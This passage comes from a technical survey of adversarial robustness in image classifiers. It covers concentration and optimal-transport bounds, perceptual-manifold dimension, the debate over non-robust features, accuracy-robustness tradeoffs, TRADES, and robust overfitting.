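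But a perfect classifier in this example changes its prediction only when the true class changes, so these alterations are not adversarial examples. Because the density is bounded, the classes must also lie close together. The concentration inequality for the cube implies that two sets that each fill a tenth of it are never more than about 1.7 apart. The theorem is less informative for ℓ∞ perturbations because its bound on the cube becomes vacuous as the dimension grows.

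Dohmatob and colleagues extended this kind of result to attackers who can change an input in only a few directions. If the data are standard normal in 3,072 dimensions and a linear classifier splits them in half, an attacker restricted to about 55 random directions can change the prediction for roughly 68% of inputs with perturbations of length 7.4. This may help explain why some attacks succeed without access to the network's gradients. One such attack on ImageNet changed as few as 1,665 of about 150,000 values and succeeded more than 98.6% of the time.

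### The least robust risk any classifier can reach

Optimal transport gives a lower bound on robust risk that doesn't require concentration. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) starts from pairs of examples with different classes. If both examples can be changed into the same input within the allowed radius ε, no classifier can be right about both after the attack. Suppose a test set has 100 images from each of two classes, and 30 non-overlapping pairs can be formed, each with one image from each class at most 2ε apart. The attacker can move both images in each pair to their midpoint, so every classifier gets at least 30 of the 200 images wrong, a robust risk of at least 15%. The best bound of this kind equals the lowest robust risk an unrestricted classifier can achieve.

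The same reasoning applies to continuous distributions. Suppose two equally common classes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and their centres are 6 apart. The best classifier has a standard risk of Φ(−3), or 0.13%. With ε = 2, an attacker can move every input 2 units towards the other class, which leaves the centres only 2 apart. No classifier can then have a risk below Φ(−1), or 16%. This result doesn't depend on the dimension, which only affects how large the move is relative to the input. A move of 2 is about 4% of an input's length in 3,072 dimensions but a very large change in two.

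*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) derives related bounds from the high-dimensional geometry of each class. On a finite set of images, however, the pairing bound is zero if all images from different classes are more than 2ε apart, so its value on a real dataset depends on how far apart the classes are.

### Do real images concentrate?

Image classifiers do make errors, so the first step of the isoperimetric argument holds, but the second is doubtful. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set containing 1% of handwritten digits by taking a half-space along the direction in which the digits vary most. The average ℓ2 distance from a digit to this set was 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance from a digit to the nearest error was only 1.3. Digits vary far more in some directions than in others, so errors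 can be both rare and distant, and the geometry does not rule out a much more robust network.

In *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019), Mahloujifar and colleagues developed a general method for estimating this room. For a given error rate, they searched for the set of inputs that gains the least probability when widened by ε. In most settings, the best robustly trained models had much higher robust risks than concentration required. For CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, their best set implied a robust risk of 18.1%. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) reduced this to 6.3% at the same error rate by searching over half-spaces. Concentration would therefore allow a robust accuracy of 93.7%. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli examined a range of networks,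 and one of the most robust reached only 71.1%.

These estimates show that concentration doesn't force robust accuracy to be as low as it is now, but they don't show that anyone can train a classifier to reach the limit. The hypothetical classifier is wrong exactly on the chosen half-space and right everywhere else, which its designer could ensure only by knowing the true labels. Real errors are also unlikely to fill a half-space. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) accounts for how much people disagree about each image's label, and argues that this gives a more accurate estimate of the limit than concentration alone.

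Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the bounded-density assumption by enclosing each class of images in a box aligned with the class's principal directions. They expressed the box's volume as exp(−λn), where n is the number of pixel values. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96. The classes therefore occupy an exponentially shrinking share of the cube of possible images, and their densities must reach at least exp(λn) somewhere. With λ = 0.80, the theorem of Shafahi and co-authors is informative only when the root-mean-square change per pixel value exceeds about 0.5, half of the full range. The volumes are rough because computing them required tens of thousands of altered copies of the images, but the theorem is very far from informative for small changes.

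Yet attacks became easier at higher resolutions. The researchers trained 192 networks on three datasets, shrinking the original images to make the lower-resolution versions. For the most robust network at each resolution, they measured the mean squared change per pixel value needed to fool it on 90% of images. From 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, the required change fell about 6-fold for photographs of food and more than 20-fold for computer-generated images.

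The number of pixel values rises 39-fold over the same range. The mean squared change would fall 39-fold if the required ℓ2 distance stayed fixed, as in the concentration theorems, and would not fall if the change per pixel stayed fixed, as in Tanay and Griffin's linear classifiers. The measured decrease is between these two. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is data geometry or network architecture.

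### Attacks that leave the data's surface

If natural images occupy few dimensions, nearly all directions in input space lead away from them. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) model each class as a curved surface of dimension k in a space of dimension d. A classifier can be right everywhere on this surface and still wrong just beside it. To be robust, it must be right throughout a tube of radius ε around the surface, and the tube has the full dimension d. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argue that when the codimension, d − k, is high, an attacker has many directions in which to push an input off the surface.

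They also proved that no single boundary is best for every norm. For two concentric spheres, the boundary most robust in ℓ2 lies halfway between them, which is 0.15 from the inner sphere with the radii of Gilmer's experiment. The boundary most robust in ℓ∞ comes within about 0.03 of the inner sphere in 500 dimensions, so a classifier trained for ℓ∞ robustness can be vulnerable to ℓ2 attacks without having overfitted.

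Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, studied networks with one hidden layer trained on data in a linear subspace. Such networks are plausibly fragile because plain gradient descent changes a hidden neuron's weights only by adding multiples of the training inputs. If these inputs span 20 of 3,072 dimensions, the weights in the other 3,052 directions keep their random starting values. These weights don't affect the scores of unaltered inputs, but an attacker can exploit them by moving an input in those directions.

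Leaving the surface cannot be the whole explanation, because the attack in Gilmer's experiment stayed on the sphere and still found errors.

### Why random noise stays harmless

Random noise rarely fools a linear classifier, even when an error is close by, because most of its contributions to the score cancel. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, put a limit on how often it can succeed. Suppose an input lies at distance ε from a flat boundary, and a tester adds noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius δ, with δ at least ε. The probability that the noise crosses the boundary is at most

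½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

For n = 3,072 and noise up to ten times as long as the smallest successful attack, this is about one in ten million.

In high dimensions, a classifier can be highly accurate and still be easily fooled by small input changes. In one model, each class is spread evenly through a ball of radius 1, and the two centres are 0.1 apart. In three dimensions the balls overlap almost completely, and even the best classifier is often wrong. In 10,000 dimensions the best classifier makes fewer than two errors per million inputs, because nearly all the points in each ball are close to the plane that runs through its centre, parallel to the boundary between the classes. A typical point is therefore only about 0.05 from the boundary.

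Sutton and colleagues tested real networks by attacking each image, then trying 2,000 random perturbations on every image for which the attack succeeded. The noise columns in the table show the share of these images for which at least one random perturbation also fooled the network. Perturbation lengths are relative to the smallest attack found. For the first three datasets, the networks distinguished two classes at a time, and the figures are medians over these pairs of classes.

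| Test images | Accuracy | Fooled by attack | Noise up to 2× | Noise up to 5× | Noise up to 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.8% | 90.0% | 0.2% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 99.4% | 53.0% | 0.1% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 98.5% | 77.0% | 0.4% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet (ResNet-50) | 70.8% | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |

As the theory predicts, noise was much less effective on ImageNet, which has the most dimensions. But the CIFAR-10 figure for the longest noise is far too high for a flat boundary. If each perturbation has a one in ten million chance of success, 2,000 perturbations should fool the network on at most about one image in 5,000. The boundary could be curved, or the attack could have overestimated the distance to it. If the nearest boundary were only half as far away as the attack found, the bound would rise to about 1% per perturbation, and 2,000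 perturbations could fool the network on almost every image.

### How much of input space does a network assign to one class?

Salvatore and colleagues argue that the important dimension is that of the network's perceptual manifold, not that of the input space or the data. They define the perceptual manifold for each class as the set of all inputs to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. They sampled this set by starting from random pixel noise and following the gradient until the probability passed 0.9.

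They measured how many directions the samples spread over using the participation ratio, (Σλⱼ)²/Σλⱼ², where the λⱼ are the variances along the principal directions. If k directions have equal variance and the others have none, the ratio is k. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For natural images of a single class, it was about 10, and another estimate based on distances between neighbouring images gave about 20. For an ImageNet network, the ratio was over 130,000 out of 150,528. For CLIP, a model that matches images to text, it was similarly high for a string of random letters and for "a photo of a bedroom".

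These values measure the set's spread, not its strict dimension, which is always 3,072. A network's probabilities vary continuously with the input, so every point in the set has a small ball around it that also lies in the set.

#### Distance to an ellipsoid

Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set spread over so many directions must come close to every image. In their simplified model, the set is a solid ellipsoid of dimension d, centred at a random point of a cube with D dimensions. The expected squared distance from another random point is

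distance² ≈ (D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root-mean-square length of the ellipsoid's half-axes. The 1/6 is the mean squared difference between two random points along one coordinate. The ellipsoid doesn't extend into D − d of the directions, so each of these contributes the full 1/6. In the other d directions, the typical distance from the centre is √(d/6), and only the part beyond R counts.

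For D = 3,072 and d = 20, the squared distance is about 509. For full-dimensional ellipsoids with half-axes between 6 and 30, chosen to match the estimated volume of an ordinary network's set, the simulation gave about 50. The formula gives only about 11 here because it replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere, which understates the effect of the short axes. Even a squared distance of 11 corresponds to a distance of 3.3, about twice the 1.7 that an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 allows on CIFAR-10. The model explains why the distance shrinks as the dimension rises, but not why real adversarial perturbations are so small.

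#### The test on 18 networks

The hypothesis predicts that the perceptual manifolds of more robust networks have lower dimension and lie further from a random point. Salvatore and colleagues found both patterns in 18 CIFAR-10 networks. The most robust networks had participation ratios of about 250, far above the 10 for natural images. The squared distance from random noise was about 600 for the manifolds of lowest dimension and fell towards zero as the dimension rose. In the most robust networks, samples from a few classes with low-dimensional manifolds were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer, but most other samples looked like noise. The relationship between robustness and dimension also held on ImageNet.

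Salvatore and colleagues conclude from a correlation that robustness requires a much lower dimension. The correlation cannot establish this, because adversarial training changes many properties of a network at once and nobody has varied the dimension alone. One network had 43.2% robust accuracy even though the participation ratios of its classes ranged from 1,397 to 3,016, so a network can become considerably more robust while its perceptual manifolds still spread over thousands of directions.

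The sampling method may also create part of the correlation. Each search starts from noise spread evenly over all 3,072 directions. If a network is fragile, the search stops after a short distance, and the samples keep nearly all of the noise's spread. A high participation ratio could then be a result of fragility rather than its cause. The 0.9 threshold is also stricter for robust networks. Ordinary networks often give correctly classified test images a probability of at least 0.95, but robust ones give them only 0.6 to 0.7, so the search in a robust network has to find inputs more extreme than typical photographs. A stronger test would reduce the dimension directly during training, without adversarial examples, and then measure robust accuracy.

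## Do networks rely on patterns that are predictive but fragile?

The explanations so far mostly treat adversarial examples as errors caused by a network's geometry or the space it works in. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that many of them instead exploit patterns the network was right to learn. In their account, image datasets contain patterns that predict the class of new images but that small perturbations can reverse. Training rewards only accuracy, so a network uses these patterns alongside the ones people recognise, such as ears or a tail. An attacker can then change the prediction by reversing the fragile patterns, while a person still sees the same animal.

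### Useful, robust and non-robust patterns

What this literature calls a "feature" is an input pattern. Formally, it is any function f that turns an image into a number, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. Each activation in a network's last hidden layer is one such function, and Ilyas and colleagues treat these activations as the patterns that the network uses. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they use these definitions:

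- A pattern is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, so that the sign of f tends to match the class.
- It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker makes y·f(x + δ) as small as the perturbation radius allows on every image.
- It is useful but non-robust if it is useful and the attacker can make the average negative.

For example, suppose y·f(x) averages 0.3. If the attacker can lower y·f(x) by 0.1 on every image, the average is still 0.2 and the pattern is robust. If the attacker can lower it by 0.5, the average becomes −0.2 and the pattern points to the wrong class on average.

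Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, objected that every dataset has non-robust patterns by this definition. For any robust pattern, one can define a second function that matches it on all real images but has the opposite sign right next to them. The definition alone therefore establishes very little, and the thesis depends on experiments with patterns that networks actually learn.

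### Removing the fragile patterns

In their first experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built a version of CIFAR-10 that contained mainly the patterns used by a robust, adversarially trained network. For each training image x, they picked a starting image without regard to x's class and changed its pixels until the network gave it nearly the same feature vector as x. They then labeled the new image with x's label. Patterns the network ignores still come from the starting image, so they no longer predict the label.

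A new network trained on these images without any attacks had good accuracy on the normal test images and kept a substantial part of it under attack. When Ilyas and colleagues built the dataset with an ordinary network instead of a robust one, a network trained on it was accurate but had almost no robustness. Since the training method was the same both times, the difference must have come from the data.

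This experiment may have overestimated robustness. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) repeated the construction and found only limited robustness under AutoAttack with ℓ∞ perturbations.

### Learning from wrong labels

The second experiment used only fragile patterns. For each training image, Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class, perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and then labelled it with that class. To a person, the resulting dataset looks mislabelled, since a picture of a dog might carry the label "cat". They trained a new network on this dataset and tested it on normal images with correct labels. Their other dataset, Restricted ImageNet, uses a subset of the ImageNet classes.

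| Training data | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, target class fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most surprising. If every dog is labelled "cat", a person who studied the dataset would learn to call dogs "cats" and get the test images wrong. The second network got 43.7% of them right, when guessing would give 10%. Only the perturbation connects the dog pictures with cats, so it must contain something that also occurs in real photographs of cats. If the attack had exploited only meaningless quirks of the first network, learning them would not have helped the second network classify normal images.

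The result with random target classes is weaker evidence. For example, a robust pattern might equal +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack might be able to shift it by 0.1. Random labels remove the correlation between the pattern and the label, but the attack restores a correlation of about 0.1, which the new network could learn. Goh (2019) tested this in *Robust Feature Leakage* by training a linear classifier on the randomly relabelled images, using only ten robust patterns. The classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Goh compares this with a total accuracy of 88%, which seems to be the Restricted ImageNet figure. The CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%, so robust patterns may explain a larger share of it than Goh's comparison suggests.

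With fixed target classes, the robust patterns still indicate the original class, and a shift of 0.1 cannot reverse them. Goh's classifier scored only 6.8% in this case, worse than guessing, so robust patterns do not explain the 43.7%.

The thesis would also explain why attacks transfer between networks. Networks trained on similar images can learn the same fragile patterns, and a perturbation that reverses these patterns will fool all of them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on relabelled images made by attacking a ResNet-50. The more an architecture learned from these images, the more often attacks on the ResNet-50 fooled it. Superposition, which Gorton and Lewis consider a major cause of adversarial examples, is a rival explanation.

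### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful pattern. He attacked one CIFAR-10 network while requiring ten others, trained from different random starts, to keep giving the correct answer. Each step lowered the first network's loss for the target class and the average loss of the other ten for the true class. He then repeated the relabelling experiment, moving each label to the next class in the list. The table shows his results for an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

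| | Ordinary PGD attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success against the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Success against a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy on normal test images after training on the relabelled images | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Agreement with the shifted labels on the same test images | 40.4% | 75.9% |

A new network trained on images from Nakkiran's attack learned to give each class the name of the next one, as a person would from the same images. It learned almost nothing about the true classes from the perturbations.

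Nakkiran also built a dataset without any fragile patterns. Its images are all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With black as −1 and white as +1, a linear classifier is robust to changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. He trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones. Changes of 0.01 then flipped its answer on almost every test image. The network had still been robust after one pass through the data, so the fragility came from fitting the wrong labels.

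Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful patterns, or that the dataset alone causes them. They added that Nakkiran's attacks do not transfer to other networks and that networks learn nothing useful from them, which supports their account of transfer. This leaves a narrower claim, that fixing a network's errors would not remove every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the distinction between examples that directly use fragile patterns and those that do not, and calls the second kind "adversarial bugs".

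### A model in which accuracy and robustness conflict

If fragile patterns help a network classify normal images, giving them up should reduce its accuracy. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple distribution in which this loss is unavoidable. The class y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong input, x₁, equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each of d weak inputs is normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

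Suppose d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. A single weak input has the same sign as y only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 still has mean 0.03y, but its standard deviation is only 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, so it has the wrong sign in only 0.13% of cases. A classifier that averages the weak inputs is 99.87% accurate, compared with 95% for one that uses only the strong input.

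An attacker who can change every input by up to ε = 2η = 0.06 can shift the mean of the weak inputs' average from 0.03y to −0.03y by moving each weak input 0.06 towards the wrong class. The averaging classifier is then right only 0.13% of the time. The same change moves the strong input only from 1 to 0.94, so the classifier that relies on it remains 95% accurate.

No other way of combining the inputs avoids the conflict. The attack on the weak inputs makes a positive example with a correct strong input statistically indistinguishable from an unaltered negative example with a wrong one, so a classifier must treat the two alike. The strong input is correct in 95% of positive examples and wrong in only 5% of negative ones, so each percentage point of standard accuracy gained by answering "negative" lowers robust accuracy by 19 points. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with a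 standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ. With 99% standard accuracy, robust accuracy cannot exceed 19%.

More training data does not help, because the conflict is built into the distribution. The conflict also depends on who decides the true class. Under the definition of Suggala and colleagues, the attack counts as adversarial if the reference is a person who notices only the strong input, which is the case the model is meant to represent. It would not count if the reference were the Bayes-optimal classifier, because the attack changes that classifier's answer too.

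Tsipras and colleagues found similar behaviour in linear classifiers of handwritten digits. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the class, whereas robust training gave them none. An ordinary classifier trained only on the strongly correlated pixels was also robust. Training it on more pixels made it more accurate but less robust.

### What TRADES bounds

TRADES, the training method of Zhang and colleagues, lets the user choose how much accuracy to give up. It comes from a bound on robust risk. For two classes, let f(x) be a score whose sign is the prediction, and let φ(a) = max(1 − a, 0), a standard training loss called the hinge loss. Write L(f) for the average of φ(y·f(x)), L\* for its lowest achievable value, and R\* for the lowest achievable standard risk. Then for any λ > 0,

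robust risk − R\* ≤ [L(f) − L\*] + average of max φ(f(x)·f(x + δ)/λ),

where the maximum is over all allowed perturbations δ.

The bound follows from splitting robust risk into standard risk and boundary risk. The term in square brackets limits how far the standard risk can exceed R\*, and the last term limits the boundary risk. If an allowed perturbation changes the sign of the score, f(x)·f(x + δ) is negative and φ is greater than 1, so every such input adds at least 1 to the sum being averaged. With λ = 1, a score that falls from 2 to −0.5 adds 2. A score that falls only to 0.25 still adds 0.5, so training also penalises inputs that come close to the boundary without crossing it. For other suitable losses, the bound applies a loss-dependent function to the term in brackets.

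TRADES minimises L(f) plus the last term, and a larger 1/λ puts more weight on robustness. When Zhang and colleagues raised 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under a PGD attack rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, while standard accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. On handwritten digits, with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, robust accuracy rose from 91.1% to 95.7%, while standard accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 99.2%.

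The bound doesn't imply that accuracy and robustness must conflict. Zhang and colleagues prove that it is tight, meaning only that its two sides nearly coincide for some distributions and classifiers. On other data, perhaps including photographs, one classifier might make both terms small.

### How far apart are the classes?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that a classifier that is both accurate and robust does exist for standard image datasets. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the closest training image of a different class. If the smallest such distance is more than 2ε, an attacker who can change each pixel by at most ε cannot turn two images of different classes into the same image.

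| Dataset | Usual ε | 2ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| House numbers | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The figures for the last two datasets leave out a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. All the distances exceed 2ε, so the optimal-transport lower bound is zero for these images.

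Yang and colleagues then proved that if every possible image of one class is at least 2r from every possible image of another, some classifier is perfectly accurate and robust to any change smaller than r. This classifier assigns an input to the class that contains the closest possible image. An image changed by less than r is still less than r from its own class and, because it started at least 2r from the other classes, more than r from them, so the prediction stays correct. If the separation of 0.212 measured on CIFAR-10 held for all possible images, r would be 0.106, more than three times the usual perturbation radius.

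The distribution that Tsipras and colleagues used does not meet this condition, because its strong input is sometimes wrong and its weak inputs can take any value in either class. Yang and colleagues concluded that current training methods cause the conflict and that it is not inherent in image classification.

The most basic weakness of this argument is that the measurements cover only the images in the datasets, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, while the theorem needs the distance between all possible images of different classes. Also, the ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest difference in any of their 3,072 values, and two different photographs will usually differ by more than 0.062 in at least one value, whatever they show. A dataset with arbitrary labels would therefore probably look well separated too.

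The theorem also doesn't give a way to find the classifier, which depends on the distance to every possible cat or dog. Using only the distances to the training images can fail even if the classes are separated. Suppose a test photograph of a cat is 0.25 from the nearest training image of a dog and 0.40 from the nearest training image of a cat. The photograph is far enough from the dog to pass the separation test, but a classifier that picks the nearest training image would still label it a dog.

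Adversarial training doesn't guarantee that a network will be robust on new images. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of about 93% on the training images but only 43.5% on test images. According to *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020), learning a robust linear classifier can take many more examples than learning an accurate one, even if a perfect one exists.

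Networks can also rely on fragile patterns when a robust classifier exists. Ilyas and colleagues describe a task for which some classifier is perfectly accurate and robust, but ordinary training finds one that is accurate and fragile.

### Testing against the best possible classifier

Richardson and Weiss (2021) constructed realistic image datasets for which they could compute the Bayes-optimal classifier, to separate the effect of the data from that of training. In *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, they report that certain asymmetries between the classes make even this classifier vulnerable. For example, two classes might differ only in their spread along one direction, with both centred at 0 but with standard deviations of 0.01 and 1. The optimal classifier then chooses the narrower class only within about 0.03 of the centre, so a tiny change can move an image of that class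 across the boundary.

Richardson and Weiss found that on symmetric datasets the optimal classifier was robust, but convolutional networks trained on the same images were still vulnerable. They also trained support vector machines with a radial kernel, which classify an image by its similarity to stored training examples, and these were consistently robust. They report the same trend on real images. At least some of the vulnerability must therefore come from the networks or their training rather than from fragile patterns in the data.

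### Are fragile patterns useful beyond classification?

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) finds that predictive but fragile patterns also occur in medical images. On a dataset of organ images, the parts of an image that most influenced a robust network were more anatomically meaningful than those that most influenced an ordinary network, and they changed less under attack.

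It is less clear whether these patterns are useful outside supervised classification, in which a network learns from labelled images. Li and colleagues argued that a truly useful pattern should also help networks that learn without labels. Following the method of Ilyas and colleagues, they built datasets with only robust or only fragile patterns. They trained networks on these datasets using supervised classification and three methods that don't need labels: contrastive learning, which matches different versions of the same image; masked image modelling, which fills in missing parts; and diffusion, which removes noise. They trained a linear classifier on each network's internal activations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained with the original images.

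Li and colleagues concluded that fragile patterns are shortcuts specific to one way of learning. On Tiny-ImageNet, fragile patterns gave 0.65 of the original accuracy with supervised learning but 0.14 with diffusion, while robust patterns gave 0.88 with supervised learning and 0.86 with diffusion. On CIFAR-10, contrastive learning reached 0.43 with fragile patterns and 0.79 with robust ones. Attacks made for networks trained in one of these ways rarely fooled networks trained in another.

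This limits the thesis without refuting it. Ilyas and colleagues defined a useful pattern as one that correlates with the class label, and a network that learns without labels has no particular reason to learn such patterns. Li and colleagues also extracted all of their fragile patterns from supervised networks, which favours supervised learning in the comparison. Networks trained to fill in missing parts or remove noise may rely on fragile patterns of their own, and extracting patterns from those networks could test this.

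## Why does robustness on training data not carry over to new data?

Adversarially trained networks often lose much of their robustness on new images. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) cites an adversarially trained residual network on CIFAR-10. Under a PGD attack, it classified about 96% of the training images correctly, but only 47% of the test images. This difference of 49 percentage points is the network's generalisation gap for robust risk. Without an attack, the gap on CIFAR-10 is much smaller.

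### Robust overfitting

Part of the gap between robustness on training data and on new data appears late in training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tracked networks throughout adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy on test images peaked soon after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of the optimiser's steps) and then fell, while the robust loss on the training images kept improving. They called this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried. The table shows test accuracy when robust accuracy was highest and at the end of training.

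| Dataset | ℓ∞ radius | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, end | Standard accuracy, same best point | Standard accuracy, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

On the first three datasets, standard accuracy rose slightly while robust accuracy fell, so a researcher who checked only unaltered images would have missed the drop. For ImageNet, Rice and colleagues further trained a published network, and its final accuracy varied a lot from one pass through the data to the next.

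The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, measured robust accuracy on them during training, and kept the version of the network that scored highest. For a small residual network on CIFAR-10, this version had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test images, almost the same as the 53.3% they got by using the test images to choose the version.

Early stopping also changes how training methods compare, and it largely explains the apparent lead of TRADES over plain adversarial training. The published robust accuracy of TRADES on CIFAR-10 was 56.6%, but it fell to 49.4% when Rice and colleagues continued training to the end. Plain adversarial training, stopped at its best point, reached 57.7% with the same architecture and attack.

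Penalties on large weights and two ways of distorting the training images did no better than early stopping, and only extra data clearly did better. When Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier and also stopped early, the small network's robust accuracy rose from 53.1% to 59.8%. Later networks have reached higher robust accuracy, such as 71.1% for one in the study by Salvatore and co-authors. These networks differ in size, data and training method, so we can't tell from this figure how much of the improvement came from less overfitting.

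### When one example is enough for accuracy but not for robustness

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that robustness can require extra examples even when the data are very simple, which may explain why extra data helps.

The model has two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. An example of class y is the vector yθ plus normally distributed noise, with standard deviation σ in each of its d entries. The vector θ has length √d, so its entries are about 1 in size. The learner has to estimate θ from the examples.

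Suppose d = 10,000, σ = 6 and every entry of θ is +1 or −1. A learner with a single example can use w = yx as the weights of a linear classifier. These weights equal θ plus so much noise that each has the right sign only 57% of the time. But because there are 10,000 weights, the score of a new positive example averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 3,650, so it is negative in only about 0.3% of cases.

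An attacker who can change every entry by ε = 0.25 can lower this score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is about 48,500, mostly because of noise, so the attack removes about 12,100 from a score that averages 10,000. The robust risk is roughly 70%.

More examples help because averaging n of them reduces the noise in each weight to σ/√n and leaves the part that comes from θ unchanged. The robust risk falls to about 30% with two examples and below 1% with five.

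The √d factor comes from the same calculation. When noise dominates the weights, the attack removes about 0.8 · ε · (σ/√n) · d from a score of about d, so the score stays positive only if n exceeds about 0.64 · ε²σ². One example is enough for standard accuracy if σ is at most a constant times d^(1/4). At the largest such σ, σ² is proportional to √d, so robustness requires a number of examples proportional to ε²√d.

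#### Why no algorithm can avoid it

Schmidt and colleagues also proved a lower bound that applies to every learning algorithm, not only averaging. With fewer than ε²√d / log d examples, up to a constant factor, the average robust risk is close to 1/2, the risk of a classifier that always gives the same answer.

In this proof, θ is random, with standard normal entries. Given n examples, the learner's best estimate of θ is a vector z, whose entries are typically about √(n/(σ² + n)) in size. Given these examples, new positive examples are normally distributed around z and new negative ones around −z. If no entry of z is larger than ε in size, the attacker can subtract z from every positive example and add it to every negative one. Both classes then have the same distribution, centred on zero, so no classifier can distinguish them.

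The attacker uses only one perturbation for each class, and the same two perturbations work against every algorithm trained on those examples. The model therefore also produces adversarial examples that transfer between classifiers.

The theorem describes growth with d and is weak at moderate sizes. With d = 10,000, σ = 6 and one example, the largest entry of z is typically about 0.65, so the proof gives no useful bound at ε = 0.25, even though the single-example classifier is fragile there. The theorem also doesn't show that CIFAR-10 is too small, because the dataset has 50,000 training images, while √d is only about 55 for images with 3,072 dimensions. It shows that standard and robust learning can need different amounts of data, but whether they do for photographs is an empirical question.

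Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on subsets of three image datasets. The networks needed far more training images to reach a given accuracy under attack than without one. The difference was clearest on the house-number dataset, which has more than 600,000 images. Standard accuracy levelled off there with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

The number of examples needed for robustness also depends on the form of the data. In a second model, every entry of an input is +1 or −1 and agrees with the class pattern slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need about √d examples to become robust. But if a classifier first rounds every entry to the nearer of +1 and −1, it undoes any change smaller than 1, and a single example is enough. Handwritten digits are nearly black and white, and adding a similar thresholding layer to a digit network greatly reduced the number of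 images it needed for robustness. Thresholding made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose colour values are not close to two extremes.

#### Unlabelled and generated data

In the Gaussian model, the extra examples don't need labels. A classifier learned from one labelled example is right about 99.7% of the time on unaltered inputs, so it can label the rest, and the learner can then average all the examples. The few wrong labels barely change the average. The 500,000 extra images in the experiment by Rice and colleagues were labelled this way. An ordinary, fragile classifier can help train a robust one because labelling requires only standard accuracy.

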